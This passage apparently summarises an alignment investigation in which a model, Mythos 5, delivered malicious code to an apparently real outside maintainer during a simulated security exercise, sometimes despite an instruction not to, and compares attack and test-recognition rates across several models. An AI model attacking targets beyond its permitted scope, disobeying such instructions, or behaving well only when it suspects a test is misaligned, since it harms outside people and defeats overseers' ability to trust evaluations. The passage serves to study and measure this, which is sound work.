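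The conditional rule at issue was not to attack a target if it was outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated whether the model had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated. They returned it to the point just before it submitted the code and edited the summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. A simulator answered the model's commands, so nothing reached the outside world.

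When asked directly after about four edits, the model usually said that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the investigators then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This is good evidence against a simple misunderstanding, and it shows that asking a model whether an action breaks a rule is a poor substitute for watching what it does.

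The observed rate was 3 in 25, or 12%, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The instruction also appeared in an edited summary that contained contradictory statements. An operator would normally put such a rule in the model's main instructions, where the model might follow it more reliably.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Even if the 100 exercises count as independent cases, finding no attempts only puts the rate below about 3%. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

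### What the models said about being tested

A test can overstate the risk if a model infers that its surroundings are simulated and attacks because it expects no harm to result. The test can also understate the risk, because a model may hold back if it infers that someone is testing whether it behaves well.

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. The investigators left it out of the replay findings for a similar reason. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified that purpose 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often but suspected such a test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether they were better behaved or better at recognising the test.

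They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said the test was simulated. This is sensible because Mythos 5 also called real people simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested, and repeating the same test won't fix that.

One remedy, suggested by the road tests of Volkswagen's cars, is to compare staged results with a random sample from the field. The sample can be small if the difference is large. If a system obeys in every staged encounter but breaks the rule in 10% of real ones, 30 random field encounters have a 96% chance of including at least one breach. If it breaks the rule in 1 real encounter in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 encounters for a similar chance.
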